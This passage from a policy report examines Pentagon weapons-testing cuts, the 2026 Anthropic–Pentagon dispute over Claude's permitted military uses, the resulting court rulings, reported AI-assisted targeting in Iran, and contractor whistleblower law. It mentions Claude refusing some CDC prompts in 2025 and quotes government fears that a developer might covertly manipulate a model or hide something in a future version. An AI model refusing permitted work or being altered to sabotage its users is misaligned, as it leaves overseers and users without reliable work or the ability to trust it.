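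GAO concluded that the cuts made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. It did not identify a weapon for which this had happened, but any missed faults might take years to appear. Part of its evidence came from the office's own staff, who had an interest in getting colleagues back, but the fall in posts and oversight does not depend on their opinions.

Congress responded in section 904 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. Lawmakers also asked the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but it had not done so by May 2026. The House then passed its defence bill for 2027 on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The House bill includes a section on the office's deputy directors, according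 to Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation.

### What the public can still learn about Aegis

The test office kept writing annual reports after the cut, but on 30 July 2026 it removed the links to 25 years of them from its website. POGO, a group that campaigns for government oversight, found that the files still opened at their old addresses on 17 August and published copies. By the end of that month, readers needed a Defense Department access card to use the collection, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

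These reports had been public for years, so foreign intelligence services could already have copied them. AI makes it easier to search thousands of pages for patterns, but removing the reports mostly affects people who did not keep copies and outsiders who want to follow future reports. The law also requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version that needs no distribution restrictions (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

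The latest entry on Aegis, DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, shows how much the office already withheld. (DOT&E is the office's usual abbreviation.) The entry covers fiscal year 2025 and gives these verdicts on several versions of the Navy's air-defence system:

| Version | Does it work in combat? | Is it reliable and usable enough? | Can it withstand cyber attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 9.2.3, Capability Package 22-1 | Secret | Not at present | Test due in fiscal year 2026 |
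| Baseline 9 series as a whole | Not enough data | Not enough data | Not enough data |
| Baseline 10 | Not enough data | Not enough data | Not enough data |

Readers can therefore learn that one version breaks down or is unavailable too often, but not whether it can shoot down a missile or tell a friendly aircraft from a hostile one. The entry does report that testing "continues to demonstrate" problems with the Aegis displays and the SPY-1 radar that the office had asked the Navy to correct the year before. It also reports that mechanical and electrical faults aboard the cruiser USS Chosin shortened a test in March 2025.

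According to the entry, the Navy received the first destroyer with Baseline 10 in June 2023 and expects to finish that version's operational tests in fiscal year 2028. For about five years, the Navy will own at least one ship whose combat system the test office has not fully assessed. Congress needs to know this to decide whether to pay for more, though an enemy might also gain a little from the information.

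### The case for speed

Hegseth has argued for taking more risk during procurement. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, when he announced that the whole system would now be organised around speed of delivery. His AI strategy of January 2026 called for the military to have new AI models within 30 days of their public release and set up a board that could waive requirements not fixed by law. It also described moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend.

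Under such a policy, a board can waive internal rules but not the operational test that the law requires of major programmes. However, the law does not explicitly give the test office oversight of programmes on the middle tier, a faster procurement pathway. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 such programmes. Some of its staff feared that the services would choose this pathway to avoid tests.

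Some in Congress share Hegseth's wish for speed. Democrats on the House Armed Services Committee complained in their *FY26 NDAA Summary* (2025) that programmes took too long to develop and put into use. The Senate Appropriations Committee, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, listed slow procurement and slow learning from recent battlefields among the weaknesses that military operations in 2026 had exposed.

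Delay can kill people, just as a fault can. Suppose a new defence against drones would save two soldiers a month, and testers want six more months. Twelve soldiers would die during the wait. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would kill 30 people, going ahead would cause three deaths on average, so even a test certain to find the fault would not justify the wait. At a 50 per cent chance, the average rises to 15 deaths, and such a test becomes worthwhile. The Dhahran attack also supports moving quickly, because the Army had finished the software correction but not yet delivered it.

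Field use can also reveal faults that a trial misses. A trial with 50 tablets, each running ten hours a day for ten days, gives 5,000 hours of use. A division with 1,000 tablets used at the same rate would give 300,000 hours in a month. If a fault appears on average once in 20,000 hours, the trial has about a 22 per cent chance of revealing it (1 − e^(−0.25)), while the division should see it about 15 times. Soldiers also notice problems that laboratory testing may miss. With an early version of NGC2's tablet software, they had to type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, and commanders got the vendors to change it.

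Learning through use works well for faults that people can see and survive. Soldiers who cannot log in will complain immediately, but they won't notice an intruder whose access is undetectable. The missing logs in the first NGC2 prototype would have weakened the case for learning through use, because engineers would have had little record to learn from. The American Patriot batteries of 1991 had the same problem because they recorded no data. Field use is also a dangerous way to find a rare fault if the fault destroys a friendly aircraft the first time it appears.

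Combat sometimes reveals what developers most need to know. Ukrainian troops reported that Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drone struggled against Russian jamming, which a peacetime range may not reproduce well. But they were depending on the drone when they discovered this. The case for early fielding is therefore strongest where the old equipment is also dangerous, commanders can limit how units use the new equipment, and someone records its failures.

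None of this requires a smaller independent test office. GAO's December 2025 audit described earlier and more frequent testing as a way to deliver weapons faster. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the audit's 13 recommendations but, according to Warren's letter, had carried out none of the 13 by August 2026. Frequent updates add to the testers' work. If each programme on the office's list released a new version every month, the office's 45 civilian posts would have to cover more than 2,000 versions a year, or about 46 per post.

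## AI developers and their military customers, 2018 to 2026

The AI models that Hegseth wants within 30 days of their release come from companies that sell mainly to civilians. Some of these companies, and many of their staff, have tried to limit how armed forces use the models.

In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to pull out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone video. They wrote that Google should not be "in the business of war". In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and Palantir now supplies the system that grew out of it.

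The people who signed the letter objected to military work as such, not to errors in the software, so more accurate software would not have satisfied them. By contrast, an engineer who says a system is unsafe makes a claim that tests can support or refute. The Pentagon can respond to a moral refusal by hiring another company, as it did with Maven, but when the technology itself is unreliable, a new supplier helps only if its product is better.

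Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, made moral and technical claims while negotiating a contract during its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon attacks without a person's approval. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while these terms were in force, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement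 worth up to $200 million with the company.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered every Pentagon AI contract to include an "any lawful use" term. Meanwhile Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, were exchanging emails and draft contract language.

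Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until five o'clock on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

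Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

### A warning inside a contract

Anthropic's objections contained several different claims:

| Use | Technical warning | Contract condition | Ethical or political objection |
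|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Claude cannot yet do this reliably | The Pentagon may not use Claude for it | Such weapons could help a government impose totalitarian rule |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Claude might collect more about people than its user intended | The Pentagon may not use Claude for it | It violates fundamental rights, and existing law did not foresee it |

Better engineering would answer the technical warning about autonomous weapons, but it would worsen the political danger by making the weapons more reliable. An official who read both Amodei's emails about Claude's limits and his public essay of January, which called for "bright red lines", could reasonably have wondered whether any test result would lead Anthropic to lift its prohibition. The company encouraged that doubt when it told the court that removing the restrictions would "contradict our deeply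 held values".

The contract condition changed the argument even more. Under the Pentagon's usual safety rules, a named official who is told that a system has a dangerous limitation can restrict its use, pay for a repair or sign to accept the risk. A contractual prohibition removes the last option, so Michael had good reason to resist the condition even if he believed everything Amodei told him about Claude. He could also have accepted the warning but rejected the condition, for instance by contracting for "all lawful uses" and recording that the supplier considered Claude unfit to choose targets. No public document shows that anyone proposed this or formally assessed the hazard.

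Anthropic's warning became part of a quarrel over authority. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and called its position "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael described the company as "hostile" in a memo of 2 March. Experiments on the deaf effect found that people pay less attention to bad news from someone they regard as an opponent, and by March the Pentagon's leaders plainly regarded Anthropic as an opponent.

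The surveillance objection rested mainly on rights and gaps in the law, and the Pentagon could answer it by pointing out that it had asked only for lawful uses. Its technical part, the concern that Claude might collect too much data by mistake, almost disappeared from the public argument.

### What evidence was there that Claude was unreliable?

Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's view came from training and testing Claude. In a long email of 15 January, he explained the proposed limits and said they reflected how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". Urwin (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here’s Why* that, after Hegseth's announcement of 27 February, Anthropic applied the same judgement to its competitors' models, stating that "today's frontier AI models" were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

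Lin's order summarises the emails but mentions no error rate and no test of Claude on a weapons task. It does record the undisputed general facts that models like Claude can give answers that differ from what their trainers wanted or reflect mistaken judgements in their training data, and that the danger grows when they act with little supervision. These facts are good reasons to expect mistakes, but a commander could not use them to estimate how many.

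The error rate matters. A system that chose the wrong target once in 1,000 decisions would have about a 63 per cent chance of making at least one such mistake in 1,000 strikes (1 − 0.999^1,000). At one in 100,000, the chance would be about 1 per cent. A commander would also want to compare either rate with the record of human crews. Anthropic may have had such measurements, or it may have thought the use so far beyond Claude's abilities that they were unnecessary. Boscombe Down's memo on the Chinook was more persuasive partly because it gave the number of anomalies and test hours.

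The Pentagon did not answer with measurements either. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. Their silence was weak evidence that their models were reliable, since they wanted the Pentagon's business.

Government officials later stressed AI's unpredictability, but they used it as an argument against Anthropic. Michael warned in his memo that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box" that could contain hidden biases. At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models were too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate like a piece of hardware (Huamani, *Judge*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, who later ruled for the Pentagon, had raised the same worry in May, saying that "the model is still unpredictable" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals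 Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its argument about sabotage gave it a reason to be careful with every supplier's models. A model too opaque for its buyer to rule out sabotage is also very hard to certify for choosing targets, so by making this argument the government came close to conceding Anthropic's warning about autonomous weapons.

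The Pentagon's position is partly defensible. It tests each new Claude model before use, with prompts that imitate real tasks, so it may have had its own evidence about reliability. Asking for all lawful uses also does not show that anyone planned to let Claude fire a weapon. The Pentagon may only have wanted to keep that option.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that commanders, unlike a software company, answer to elected leaders for what their forces do. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. During a drone attack there might be no time for a call. A similar rule had effectively taken Patriot out of the war in 2003. If several suppliers each forbade different uses, a commander might also have to remember which model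 could be used for what.

The government also worried about what Anthropic might do if it disapproved of an operation. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) reported that government lawyer Eric Hamilton told Lin's court the company might go beyond raising concerns and "manipulate the software". Claude had obstructed official work once, when it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem, and nobody suggested that the refusals were malicious.

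Anthropic's best argument is that a lawful use may still be beyond what a product can do. A commander breaks no law merely by relying on a model that makes too many mistakes, so a clause limited to lawful uses doesn't prevent this. The developer has seen more of the model's failures than anyone else and is well placed to describe them. Anthropic also stated its limits openly before the Pentagon signed, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier. He said the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

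The Pentagon seems to have the stronger case on who should decide, and Anthropic on whether anyone had dealt with its warning. Neither point required the Pentagon to do more than end the contract, which Anthropic accepted it was free to do.

An Anthropic executive also aroused suspicion merely by asking a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked the conversation to Palantir and the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to the use. The administrative record does not show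 whether the executive was asking about ethics, the law or Claude's ability to do the job. If the question was about Claude's ability, the Pentagon treated an ordinary safety question as evidence against the supplier.

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
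|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | 26 March 2026: blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
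| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November | Struck down | In force, with Anthropic asking the full court to rehear the case |

Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. She found that the law concerned covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, not open insistence on a contract term. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that her order also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with it.

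By then the government had dropped much of its technical case. Michael's memo had claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it could not, the government stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Lin thought this was speculation and noted that the Pentagon decided when to install new versions.

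The Pentagon's rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk the company posed, but Michael wrote the assessment. He said reorganisations in 2025 had given the task to his office, but he was also negotiating the contract with the company. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memo, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

In September Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. His statement was accurate under the 2018 law, even though it sounded like defiance of Lin's ruling, because the designation under that law had never been suspended.

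Later that month, the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law did not require a bad motive. Anthropic shaped what Claude would and would not do each time it trained a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. According to Bot Mutiny, he accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that only its actions mattered. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law to cover deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of its terms.

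The majority said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the two courts disagreed on free speech. Lin found that public criticism had led to the punishment, while the majority in Washington attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling.

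Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and neither seriously examined the technical warning. Lin focused on why the government had acted, and the majority in Washington focused on what the word "manipulate" meant.

The Washington ruling probably leaves a developer free to tell the Pentagon that its model fails at a task, as long as it still lets the Pentagon use the model. The developer is at risk if it trains the model to refuse or enforces a restriction. But a cautious company may not rely on such a fine distinction, since Michael's memo also cited Anthropic's press statements and its executive's question against it. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision would create uncertainty for every commercial supplier.

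### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Trump's order. According to Urwin, OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to lift their guardrails for government users on unclassified systems. Google had abandoned its 2018 promise in February 2025, when it removed the ban on weapons from its AI principles.

OpenAI's terms for using its models on secret networks looked much like those the Pentagon had rejected from Anthropic. In a blog post, the company said its models could not be used for mass surveillance of Americans, for autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also said it would run the models in the cloud, keep "full discretion" over its safety systems and involve its own security-cleared staff.

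Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued that limiting customers to cloud access mattered more than the wording of a contract. This limit prevents them from building the model directly into a weapon such as a missile. But an officer or another program can still pass the model's answer to a weapon, and a model that recommends targets can contribute to a wrongful strike without being connected to a weapon.

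If OpenAI described its terms accurately, it also kept more technical control than Anthropic had. The Pentagon feared that a supplier might interfere during an operation, which would seem easier for a supplier that runs the safety systems itself than for one that hands over a finished model. Perhaps the contract limits OpenAI's control in ways its blog post does not mention, or perhaps the Pentagon trusted OpenAI more. The blog post is the company's own summary and is not enough to explain why the Pentagon accepted these terms.

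In an internal memo that leaked in early March, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the deal.

Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a petition asking their companies to adopt Anthropic's position. They demanded less than Google staff had in 2018, since Anthropic wanted to keep working for the armed forces and refused only two uses. Some employees also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. In Lin's court, 38 people from major AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage professional debate among those who best understood how the technology could go wrong. A petition can show that many specialists are worried, but it can't replace test results, and many signatories may never have worked on a military system.

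### What a developer can see

Once Anthropic had delivered Claude Gov, it could not read the Pentagon's prompts, change a model in use or shut it down, according to evidence that the government did not dispute. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and they could not affect the model's answers. The company had no technical means of enforcing its written prohibitions. To change Claude's behaviour, it had to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies would then test before deciding whether to use it.

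This weakens the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic held a veto, and also the company's ability to warn. Anthropic can report what it learned in its own tests, but it cannot find out that Claude misreads a certain kind of radar image, or that tired analysts have stopped checking Claude's answers, unless somebody tells it. Anthropic said that, apart from the argument over terms, it had received only positive feedback from its government customers about Claude's performance. That may mean Claude worked well, or that nobody reported its failures to the company.

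The Patriot programme office learned of the clock error from Israeli recordings. An AI developer needs similar records, but the most useful ones belong to the customer and may be secret. It could help to place cleared staff at the customer's sites, as OpenAI says it has done, or to give the developer regular reports that describe a failure without revealing the operation. More access would increase the Pentagon's risk of leaks, because more people could read the prompts.

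A contractor may also stand between the AI developer and the military. Much of the Pentagon's use of Claude went through Palantir, whose Maven Smart System combines intelligence and helps officers choose targets. If an officer suspects that an answer is wrong, the cause might be Claude, Palantir's software, the data or the way someone phrased the question. The officer would probably complain to Palantir first, and Anthropic might never hear about it.

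### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. Federal agencies had six months to phase Claude out, so the armed forces were still using it. The Washington Examiner, citing the Washington Post, reported that the military used Claude through Maven to identify and rank targets, and that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

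One strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing American officials, that attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

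In June, Amodei was asked about the strike. He said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported that month. His answer fits the evidence that Anthropic can see little of how the military uses Claude. The Pentagon or Palantir could have told him more, but no public evidence shows that either did.

The reported causes would call for different remedies. If a database still listed the school as a military building, even a faultless model could have recommended it as a target, and the remedy would be newer imagery. If Claude or Maven misread good data, engineers would need to correct the software. If officers approved recommendations without checking them, the problem would resemble the one Hawley described on Patriot, where people nominally controlled a system they had no time to question. A thousand targets in a day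 is one every 86 seconds, but that figure does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams work at once and planners may have prepared some strikes well in advance.

The reports of ignored warnings matter most here but are the least clear. Nobody has established publicly who gave the warnings, who received them, or whether they concerned the school, the data or the software. They may have come from intelligence officers rather than engineers or testers. We therefore can't tell whether someone failed to pass the warnings on, disputed them or accepted the risk. It is also not known whether Claude processed any information about the school.

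Anthropic's two prohibitions would not have prevented the strike if a person approved it. The company had refused to let the military use Claude to attack without human approval, but its terms allowed intelligence analysis to support human decisions. Fox News reported that the American military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" against Iran and said that people made the final choices. Anthropic and the Pentagon had spent months arguing about autonomous weapons, but both accepted the use of Claude as a decision aid, and the military was already using it that way in a war.

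## Contract duties and legal protections for people who warn

American law gives defence companies some reasons to report dangerous faults, and it protects some of the people who report them against their employer's wishes. Congress and the Pentagon wrote most of these rules with aircraft parts and false invoices in mind. An engineer who thinks an AI model is picking the wrong targets can also use them, but less easily than an engineer who has found a cracked rotor blade.

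### Three days to report a fault

*Notification of Potential Safety Issues* (2023), a clause in many defence contracts, requires a company to tell the Pentagon about certain faults. The company must report every nonconformance, meaning any departure from the contract's requirements, in parts that officials have identified as "critical safety items". For other systems and their parts, it must report any nonconformance or deficiency that may have a "safety impact", which includes deaths, injuries that need hospital treatment and the loss of a weapon system.

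The company must notify the officials who awarded and administer the contract as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours of discovering the fault or receiving credible information about it. It must follow up within five working days with a written report that includes a chronology and a list of the items that may be affected. Information is credible if it supports a reasonable belief, so the company cannot wait for proof. Reporting does not count as admitting responsibility.

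The duty also applies to subcontractors. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a subcontractor must notify the company above it and, if it knows who they are, the government's contracting officers. An AI developer that supplies the Pentagon through Palantir could therefore have to report a fault to both.

The recent rewrite of procurement rules kept the clause. In December 2025 the Pentagon issued new versions of more than half the parts of its procurement regulations, effective 1 February 2026. Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* explains that these are technically temporary exceptions, published as memoranda, so a reader who checks only the codified regulations can miss a change. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* requires contracting officers to use the clause when they buy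 critical safety items, systems and subsystems, or repairs, even if the product is commercial.

However, many AI purchases fall outside these regulations because the Pentagon often buys prototypes through "other transactions", flexible agreements that the standard procurement rules do not govern. OpenAI's $200 million award of June 2025 and Anduril's award for the NGC2 prototype were both other transactions. The 72-hour duty binds such suppliers only if their agreements include it.

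### When a wrong answer is a defect

Suppose a developer's tests show that a model for sorting satellite images labels one school in 1,000 as a military building. The model could be a "subsystem" under the clause, and a strike on a school would be a safety impact, because the definition is not limited to the deaths of particular people.

It is harder to say whether the error is a nonconformance. A cracked blade departs from its drawing, but a contract for an AI model may not specify how often the model can be wrong. "Deficiency" is broader, and the clause does not define it. A cautious company would report the result, but another could argue that some errors are normal for such models and that the customer knew this when it bought one.

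It is also unclear when the 72 hours begin. Evidence of a high error rate builds up over many tests, so there is no single moment of discovery as there is with a crack. Reporting every wrong answer would not help, because a developer's tests may produce thousands a week and the few that matter would be lost among them.

The contract could solve most of this by specifying the tasks, the test and the highest acceptable error rate. If the limit were an error on one school in 10,000, a rate of one in 1,000 would plainly be a nonconformance, and the 72 hours would start when the developer saw that result. Without such a limit, the Pentagon depends on the developer to decide what is worth reporting.

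A fault in one product may also affect other customers. The Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP) lets companies and agencies warn one another about defective and counterfeit parts. Before the 2025 rewrite, the general federal rule required contractors to report counterfeits and serious nonconformances in "common items" (those with several uses) to GIDEP within 60 days. It exempted purchases of commercial products. The Pentagon's 2026 text still calls for its larger electronics suppliers to screen GIDEP reports for counterfeits.

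A shared database would suit AI models well, because several agencies may use the same version and it may fail in the same way for each. But GIDEP's rules were designed around physical items, and the exemption for commercial products would have excluded most models. A useful entry would need to identify the model's version and the conditions that produced the error, as an entry on a bad capacitor identifies the batch.

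### Boyle and the reward for warning

A company may also want to put a warning on record to protect itself from lawsuits. The Supreme Court created this incentive in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, decided on 27 June 1988.

David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned in 1983 after his aircraft crashed into the sea off Virginia. His father argued that the manufacturer, Sikorsky, had designed the escape hatch badly. It opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded the family $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict.

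By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a defective design if it meets three conditions:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, reasoned that choosing a military design means weighing safety against combat performance, and that federal law bars lawsuits against the government over such choices. He argued that if people could sue manufacturers instead, manufacturers would raise their prices and the government would still pay for its choice. The conditions about specifications limit the protection to designs that officials had considered.

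Scalia also argued that without the duty to warn, a manufacturer would have an incentive to hide dangers, since revealing them might disrupt the contract and hiding them would carry no liability. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court without deciding whether Sikorsky met the conditions.

Justice William Brennan, dissenting, objected that Congress had considered giving contractors this protection but had never enacted it. Under *Feres v. United States* (1950), service members already cannot sue the government over injuries connected with their service. If the manufacturer is protected too, injured soldiers and their families may have nobody to sue.

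A supplier has to report only the dangers it knows about. In 1989, in a case about wiring in an F-16 fighter, a federal appeals court held that a contractor need not warn of a danger it should have known about but didn't. This weakens the incentive to look for faults, since a company that skips a difficult test has nothing to disclose. The rule also gives a company a reason to warn officials, because the company is protected once they know of the danger and keep the design, even if the crews who use the equipment never hear of the fault.

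The Supreme Court limited *Boyle* in April 2026. Winston Tyler Hencely, a soldier wounded by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan in 2016, had sued Fluor, the contractor that employed the bomber. He said Fluor had failed to supervise the man properly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), the Court ruled 6–3 that *Boyle* does not protect a contractor that fails to follow the government's instructions. The dissenters feared that such cases would have courts judge military decisions in a war zone and would expose sensitive information.

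Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026) concludes that courts must now ask whether the government required or authorised the particular conduct. An AI developer may find that hard to show. *Boyle* gave the example of a stock helicopter that the government orders by model number. If its hatch opens outwards, the manufacturer gets no protection, because no official chose that feature. Similarly, no official specifies how a commercial AI model will answer each question. The developer's position would be stronger if the Pentagon had set an error rate, tested the model against it and accepted the result after hearing about the model's known failures.

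### What protects an employee

*Boyle* protects companies, but the person who finds the fault may be more worried about being fired. The main protection for employees of Pentagon contractors is section 4701 of title 10, the U.S. Code's *Contractor employees*. A contractor may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish an employee for disclosing what the employee reasonably believes is evidence of one of the following:

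- gross mismanagement of a Pentagon contract, gross waste or abuse of authority
- a violation of law related to a contract
- a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety"

The employee does not have to be right, and a safety warning can qualify even if nobody has broken the law. But the danger must be specific. Courts that apply the same phrase to civil servants consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A warning that a Patriot would lose track of a Scud after running for 20 hours would probably qualify. Hawley's 1992 warning that crews would trust automation too much might not. An employer could also argue that a danger to soldiers is not a danger to the public.

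The law protects disclosures only to certain recipients, including members of Congress, representatives of its committees, inspectors general, GAO, law enforcement officials and courts. Inside the company, it protects disclosures to anyone responsible for investigating or addressing misconduct. It also protects disclosures to Pentagon staff who oversee or manage the contract, so an engineer can take a warning directly to the programme office. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or to the commander of the unit that uses the system.

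An employee who suffers a reprisal has three years to complain to an inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The agency head then has 30 days to decide whether to order a remedy, such as reinstatement with back pay. If the agency refuses or takes too long, the employee can sue the company and ask for a jury.

Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the burden of proof shifts to the company, which must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This matters because a company will usually give another reason. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. The paper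 argues that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case.

Section 4701 has several gaps. It does not apply to intelligence agencies, or to what their contractors disclose about intelligence work. A contractor may also punish an employee if a Pentagon official, acting within their authority, gives it a binding order to do so. The law covers only a "contract", and an employer could argue that an "other transaction" agreement is not one. It protects employees, not their companies, so it did not help Anthropic when the Pentagon excluded the company. The inspector general must investigate a valid complaint of reprisal, but the section does not require anyone to find out whether the weapon is dangerous.

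### A bill to close some of the gaps

On 21 May 2026 the Senate passed S. 4631, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, without objection. The bill, as published by congress.wiki (2026), would remove the exceptions for intelligence and for official orders. It would also protect former employees, contractors themselves, and people who refuse an order to break a law related to a contract. But it offers little to a company that the Pentagon itself has punished, such as Anthropic, because the remedies would still mostly be orders to contractors.

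Two members of the House had introduced their own bill in September 2025. Its amended text of July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026), makes changes similar to those in the Senate bill but keeps the intelligence exception. This may be the most important difference between the two bills for an engineer whose model analyses secret imagery.

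The House took up an amended version of the Senate bill on 30 November, as Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026) had announced. The ayes won a voice vote, but the bill's floor manager, Representative Glenn Grothman, objected that too few members were present. The House postponed the question, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). If Congress does not finish the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

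These protections all depend on employees being able to trust inspectors general. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. In June 2026 the House passed an anti-fraud bill that many Democrats opposed, partly because they feared it would give the administration more political influence over inspectors general (Newhouse, 2026, *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence*).

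### Nira Schwartz and the state secrets privilege

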